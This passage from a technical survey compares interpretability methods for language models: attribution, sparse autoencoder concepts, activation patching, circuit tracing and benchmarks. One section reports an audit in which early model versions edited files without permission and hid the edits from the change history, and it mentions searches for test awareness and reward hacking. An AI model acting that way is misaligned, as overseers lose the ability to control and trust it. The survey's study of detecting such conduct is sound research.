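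The comma example also shows how easily plausibility can be mistaken for faithfulness. Tan and colleagues judge the gradient less faithful because it highlights "Japan" and "Shakespearean", whereas LRP highlights "not allowed" and "commas". But the model wrote a comma despite the instruction. If the instruction had little influence on that output, a faithful method might well score other words highest.

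### Whether larger models fix the same fault

Tan and colleagues took the IFEval prompts that Qwen3-0.6B had failed and tested them on models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The larger models usually preferred the right token. When they did, the attribution scores for the instructions were clearly negative, meaning that the instructions counted against the mistake, which they had not done in the smallest model. When the larger models still failed, the scores hardly changed with size. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that the larger models improved for the right reason.

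The fall in the instruction scores is consistent with better use of the instructions, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because it partly reflects the model's new preference for the right token. AttnLRP scores add up roughly to the logit difference, so their total has to fall when a model switches to the right token. Scores for the task description and for the answer's earlier tokens also fell.

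The same caveat applies to their study of Olmo-3-7B-Think during training. They collected failures after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning and followed them through 12 later versions of the model. The scores changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, mainly for the task description and the answer's own earlier tokens. A developer could use these scores to choose which versions to examine more closely, but would need to test altered prompts to confirm what the model had learned.

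### A suggestion that the model rarely mentioned

Some faults do not show up in the text a model writes. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield et al., 2026) studied models that judged whether a story's author had behaved wrongly. Adding a suggestion that the author was in the wrong lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for a small Gemma 4 model and from 72.3% to 62.5% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Gemma acknowledged the suggestion in only 4 of 500 responses, and DeepSeek in 113 of 500.

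To locate its influence, they kept a written response fixed and computed the next-token probabilities with and without the suggestion in the prompt. They then trained a small extra network to alter the activations at the middle layer so that the probabilities under one prompt came closer to those under the other. If $z$ stands for all the alterations and $\ell(z)$ for the remaining difference between the probabilities, the improvement is

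$$U(z) = \ell(0) - \ell(z)$$

Integrated Gradients divides this improvement among the alterations at individual tokens.

High scores fell mostly on words from the question, such as "wrong" and "author", and on indentation, line breaks and punctuation. In Gemma's texts, 29.5% of the four-space indents scored in the top 5% of tokens. An annotator judging by plausibility would probably have dismissed this pattern.

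Im and colleagues checked the scores in two ways, first by removing single alterations and measuring the effect. The median rank correlation between score and effect was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.36 and 0.53 when the size of the alteration alone was used instead of the score. Half of the alterations tested were the highest-scoring ones in their text and half were random, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

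The second check matters more because the scores describe the extra network's alterations, which reproduced only 48% of the suggestion's effect in DeepSeek. Im and colleagues returned to the original model and replaced its activations at the question and filler tokens with those from a run under the other prompt, a technique called activation patching. They report that these tokens carry a substantial part of the suggestion's influence, which can change the model's justification and sometimes its judgement. In one example, removing the influence made Gemma more likely to write that the author felt "guilt" after an apology and less likely to write "suspicious".

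This is a stronger case study than the comma example because the attribution scores led to a surprising hypothesis, which a separate experiment on the unmodified model supported. However, it covers only one kind of suggestion, one dataset and two small models.

### Notices to pilots

Aviation authorities issue more than a million notices a year, called NOTAMs, to warn pilots about things like closed runways. The notices are full of abbreviations, and misreading one can be dangerous, so a model that processes them is a good candidate for explanation. Mussot, Hoofd, Jourdan and Poché presented a case study on NOTAMs in 2026 at ERTS, a conference on embedded systems.

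Poché and colleagues support their claim that Interpreto is accessible and useful in practice by citing a study that used the library in an industrial setting. Three of the study's four authors also helped write the library, so the study is not independent evidence that other engineers would find the explanations useful. Poché and colleagues advise users to treat explanations as diagnostic evidence and confirm them with further tests, such as altered inputs.

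### Auditing a model before release

Developers can also use concepts to look for undesirable behaviour in their own models, as Anthropic did in an audit reported in its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradient attributions to identify the concepts that mattered for a given output. The concepts had names such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

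According to *Section 4b* of the same summary, an automated system also sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and looked for concepts related to deception, distress, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

In the audit's most serious examples, early versions of the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it. The newsletter kenhuangus reports that this happened in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing. In one case, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the project's change history. Concepts associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during the relevant reasoning.

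The model's actions are the main evidence of concealment here. The active concepts also suggest that the model represented those actions as concealment, but only if the concepts are named accurately. A concept that is active whenever a text mentions hidden files would have been active here too.

The false alarm rate matters even more when concepts are used to search for unknown incidents. Suppose a concept is active in every transcript that involves concealment and in 1% of innocent ones. If one interaction in 100,000 involves concealment, the search flags about 1,000 innocent transcripts for each real incident. The search can still be worthwhile if people or other models review the flagged transcripts.

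Anthropic also examined whether the model recognised tests without saying so. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic looked for signs of this in the activations, then suppressed the corresponding patterns to see whether behaviour changed. This experiment can provide better evidence than the name of an active concept because it tests whether the pattern affects what the model does. Like amnesic probing, it needs a control with random directions.

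## How these methods compare with mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the internal parts and steps that produce a model's behaviour. For "The keys to the cabinet are", an attribution can show that "keys" made the plural verb more likely. A mechanistic account would also identify which attention heads carried the plural information from "keys" to the point where the model predicts the verb, and how later layers used it. Researchers usually test such accounts by changing activations while the model runs, as Im and colleagues did to trace the influence of a suggestion.

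### Patching one activation

Activation patching requires two prompts. In a common test called indirect object identification (IOI), the original prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should continue with "Mary". In the second prompt, Mary gives the apple, so the right answer is "John".

The researcher runs the model on the second prompt $x'$ and stores the activation $n(x')$ of one component, such as an attention head. The model then processes the original prompt $x$ with this activation in place of its own. If $L$ is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", the component's effect is

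$$c(n) = L\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - L(x)$$

A large fall in $L$ means that the component carries information about who receives the apple.

Activation patching is occlusion applied to a part of the network, and it has similar weaknesses. If two heads do the same job, patching either one may change the output little. The result also depends on the second prompt, which supplies the replacement activation. If both prompts describe an act of giving, a head that detects giving has nearly the same activation under both, so patching it has almost no effect even if the model's output depends on it.

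### From components to circuits

A circuit is a small part of the network that is enough to produce a behaviour. Its nodes are usually attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and its edges show which nodes pass information to which. To test a proposed circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with activations from the second prompt. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, measure the circuit's faithfulness as

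$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(N)$ is the logit difference for the full network, $m(C)$ the difference with only the circuit intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ the difference with everything replaced. If these are 4, 3 and −4, the faithfulness is 7/8. It can exceed 1 because some components work against the right answer, and a circuit without them favours that answer more strongly than the full model does.

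The test resembles sufficiency in deletion tests, but uses components instead of words. It shows only whether the circuit preserves the model's preference between two answers, not whether anyone understands how the circuit works.

### Gradient × input inside the network

Patching every component separately takes one run per component. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

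$$\hat c(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)\cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\bigg|_{x}$$

If the replacement activation is zero, this is gradient × input with the sign reversed.

In the two-word model, the estimate is exact for removing either word alone but wrong for removing both. The estimated effects of removing "not" and "good" from "not good" are +3 and +1. Removing both words changes the score by +1, but the estimates add up to +4 because, like gradient × input, they include the shared −3 twice. This kind of error matters in circuit tests because they replace many components together.

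In a transformer, the estimate can also fail for a single component, because the output does not change linearly with that component's activation. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) cites Nanda's finding that the estimate works badly for the running sum of activations, which has large values and passes through layer normalisation.

One remedy is to apply integrated gradients along the path from the original activations to their replacements. Relevance patching, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues proposed, instead replaces the gradient with a coefficient from relevance propagation. It holds attention weights constant and splits other products equally. The table applies these ideas to the two-word model.

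| Estimate | Remove "not" | Remove "good" | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual change | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| Attribution patching | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| Integrated gradients, both words moved together | +1.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Relevance patching, product split equally | +1.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Relevance patching, "not" held constant | 0 | +1 | +1 |

The remedies estimate the joint effect correctly but predict the effects of single removals less accurately than attribution patching does. In real transformers, however, noisy gradients seem to be the bigger problem. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and relevance patching with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts and eight models. For the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. The gains were smaller for attention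 blocks, and all the prompts came from three sentence templates.

Researchers can also build circuits from SAE concepts. In a small model, Pythia-70M, about 100 concepts accounted for most of the model's ability to match verbs to subjects, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half of it. Relevance patching found such circuits about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps. But these circuits also included the SAEs' reconstruction errors. Removing those errors from the residual stream severely damaged performance, so the 100 concepts were not a complete explanation.

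### Circuit tracing

Patching shows which components matter, but a component such as an attention head may have many unrelated functions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) combines learned concepts with attribution to show how one concept leads to another.

Their method trains a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE rebuilds the activation it reads, but a transcoder reads the activation and predicts what the feed-forward block will add to it. In the cross-layer version, a concept that reads from one layer can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $u^{\ell}$ the concept coefficients and $\hat y^{\ell}$ the predicted output, then

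$$u^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\,u^{k}$$

A replacement model uses these predictions in place of the feed-forward blocks. For an 18-layer model, the replacement model with the largest transcoder (10 million concepts) chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original predicted with high confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher.

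To explain one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the prediction errors back as constants and hold the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed. This version reproduces the original output exactly, and each concept's input before its threshold is a linear function of earlier concepts. The edge from concept $s$ to concept $t$ in the attribution graph is

$$A_{s\to t} = u_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ is the gradient of $t$'s input with respect to $u_s$. This is again gradient × input. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues add up influence over all paths with the same matrix sum that CAGE uses for chains of reasoning. Pruning typically removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.

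In one example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to concepts for outputting their first letters, and from there to a concept for outputting "DAG". An input attribution might highlight the same three words, but it would not show the intermediate step.

The replacement model could produce the right output by a different route from the original, so Ameisen and colleagues also removed concepts from the original model. The influence of one concept on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removal. When they made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew substantially over further layers, so short paths in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

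### What the graphs leave out

Attribution graphs hold attention weights fixed, so they do not explain why the model attended to a token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but does not show that the model attended there because "Aunt" came before "Sally". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model copied the letter B, but not how it identified 1945 as correct. Relevance propagation with constant attention has the same limitation.

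Reconstruction errors can hide other steps. When a user asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the model's refusal back to those words.

The graphs also show only active concepts, although a concept's absence can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, concepts for familiar names suppress "can't answer" concepts, so explaining an invented answer requires knowing why the "can't answer" concepts were inactive.

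The cross-layer design makes graphs simpler, with an average path length of 2.3 compared with 3.7 for transcoders trained on each layer separately. But it can merge steps that the original model performs one after another. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and people have to choose which parts to describe.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

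Mueller and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to compare methods on the same tasks. It uses four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and has one track for circuits and one for internal variables.

In the circuit track, each method proposes circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network. One score is the area under the faithfulness curve, which rewards circuits that favour the right answer. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which rewards circuits that match the full model. The table gives some results for the second score, where lower is better. Each method scores the edges of the network.

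| Method | IOI, Qwen 2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 | Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

Integrated gradients helped on IOI but did worse than attribution patching on the last two tasks. On the first score, integrated gradients over inputs beat attribution patching in all 11 model-task combinations. The better method therefore depends partly on whether the researcher wants a circuit that answers well or one that behaves like the model.

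Exact activation patching was not always best either. On the first measure for IOI, it scored higher than integrated gradients over inputs on GPT-2 (2.30 to 1.85) but lower on Qwen 2.5 (1.21 to 1.63), probably because it measures one edge at a time, while a circuit test replaces many edges together. In the 2025 shared task, a combination of four methods scored higher than either method on both models, with 2.43 on GPT-2 and 1.88 on Qwen 2.5. Arad and colleagues nevertheless found no clear winner across models and measures.

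The other track evaluates methods for finding where a model represents a variable, such as the country a city is in. Each method selects part of an activation, and the test copies that part from a prompt about one city into a prompt about another. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model's answer correctly changes or correctly stays the same. These scores are averages over layers for Llama 3.1.

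| What the test copies | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| Selected SAE concepts | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Selected dimensions of the activation | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| Directions learned for the task (DAS) | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| DAS with a nonlinear function | 84 | 70 | 72 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions from examples of the desired effect. It outperformed SAE concepts, which fits the earlier finding that simple supervised methods detect known concepts better. Selecting SAE concepts also scored lower than selecting ordinary dimensions in all 12 comparisons across the benchmark's models and variables.

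The gains from nonlinear methods need a further check. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can find a variable that the model does not contain, much as a flexible probe can memorise its labels.

### One method for words and components

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP; Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) scores words and internal components with a single backward pass. LTP starts from the output direction of the target token and carries that direction backward through the network. Multiplying the result by a word's embedding gives the word's score, and multiplying it by a component's output gives the component's score.

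LTP was tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by zeroing the highest-scoring tokens or components, and then zeroing all the others. The scores below combine the two tests, and higher is better.

| Method | Words: answers from a text | Words: film reviews | Components: facts | Components: IOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 74.8 | 30.2 | 123.5 | 86.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 61.6 | 11.1 | – | – |
| Average attention weights | 72.4 | 11.5 | – | – |
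| Attribution patching | – | – | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Attention heads ranked by activation size | – | – | 92.8 | 92.9 |

LTP did best on three of these four tests, but ranking heads by the size of their activations beat it on IOI. Jantsch and colleagues did not compare LTP with its closest competitors, AttnLRP and relevance patching. With its default weights, LTP treats products almost exactly as AttnLRP does, so the results are better evidence for this family of methods than for LTP in particular.

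LTP's ranking of 1,024 attention heads on IOI had a correlation of only 0.39 with the ranking from activation patching, mainly because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was close to arbitrary. Among the heads that had an effect, the correlation was 0.905.

LTP's best settings differed for words and components. Word scores were most accurate when LTP gave slightly more weight to the content that attention moves than to the choice of where to attend. Component scores were best with about 80% of the weight on the parts that control the flow of information. The same mathematics can be used for both, but a setting tuned on words may work poorly for components.

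### Prompts, training, cost and proof

| | Input attribution | Learned concepts | Activation patching | Circuit tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it explains | which words affected an output | which patterns in a layer affected an output | which components carry a difference between two prompts | how concepts affect each other and the output |
| Prompts | one | a dataset, then any text | a matched pair | one |
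| Training | usually none | a dictionary | none | transcoders for the whole model |
| Cost per explanation | one gradient to thousands of runs | low after training | one run per component | one backward pass per node |
| Long inputs | feasible with large units or few gradients | feasible, with many coefficients to rank | hard to match and slow | graphs become very large |
| Usual test | delete words | check labels, remove or strengthen concepts | the patch is itself a test | change concepts in the original model |

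Running time limits activation patching most on long inputs. If one run on a 10,000-token prompt takes a second, patching each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B would take 17 minutes, and patching each head separately at every token would take almost four months. Attribution patching and relevance patching would take a few seconds. On reading-comprehension questions, Jantsch and colleagues measured 129 seconds for LTP and 5,371 seconds for activation patching.

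The need for matched prompts is often a bigger obstacle than computing time. Swapping two names is easy, but a developer who wants to explain a strange sentence in a long summary may have no obvious second prompt for comparison. Circuit tracing avoids this problem but needs trained transcoders. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* computes graphs for models that already have transcoders and lets users change concepts to check the result. About a hundred concepts are active per token, so a 10,000-token prompt would produce around a million nodes before pruning.

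### Where the boundary lies

Researchers draw the line between these fields in different places. Poché and colleagues call concept analysis "a component of mechanistic interpretability" and group tools for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) under that heading, separately from attribution libraries. This classification fits the history of SAEs, but a list of concepts from one layer does not describe a mechanism until someone shows how the model computes and uses those concepts.

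*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that scoring input features, training data and model components are versions of one problem, and that researchers would benefit from studying them together. The shared formulas support this claim for inputs and components. Relevance patching also shows the practical benefit, since it applies an input attribution method to circuit discovery. However, a score for an attention head is harder to interpret than a score for a word, because the reader must first learn what the head does.

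A third position divides methods mainly by whether they intervene. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) hold in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that a causal claim about a concept requires changing the concept and measuring the result. Sarpong and Commey similarly classify most attribution methods, including all gradient-based ones, as measuring associations unless further assumptions hold.

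This division is useful, but it does not separate attribution from mechanistic interpretability. Occlusion is an input attribution method that intervenes on the text, and attribution patching is a mechanistic method that only estimates an intervention's effect.

The effect of an intervention on one prompt may also poorly predict its effect on others. Hoang and colleagues removed the same SAE concepts from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and recorded how the logits changed. Few concepts had a consistent effect. Concepts involved in recalling a city's country more often changed the logits in a small number of ways, while those involved in copying or following a rule mostly had scattered effects. That makes sense for copying, since the token to be copied differs from prompt to prompt. These results mean that a concept can have a clear name and affect an output without giving a developer a reliable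 way to control the model.

Gao and colleagues class all of these techniques as post-hoc, including causal interventions. They consider interventions more faithful for a particular behaviour, but note that the detailed results are hard to combine into an account of the whole model. Circuit tracing still has this problem because its graphs explain one prompt at a time, as do Tan and colleagues' graphs of individual failures. Ameisen and colleagues also directly studied the transcoder's weights, which apply to every prompt. They found the weights harder to interpret than the graphs, but used them to explain how the model adds small numbers.
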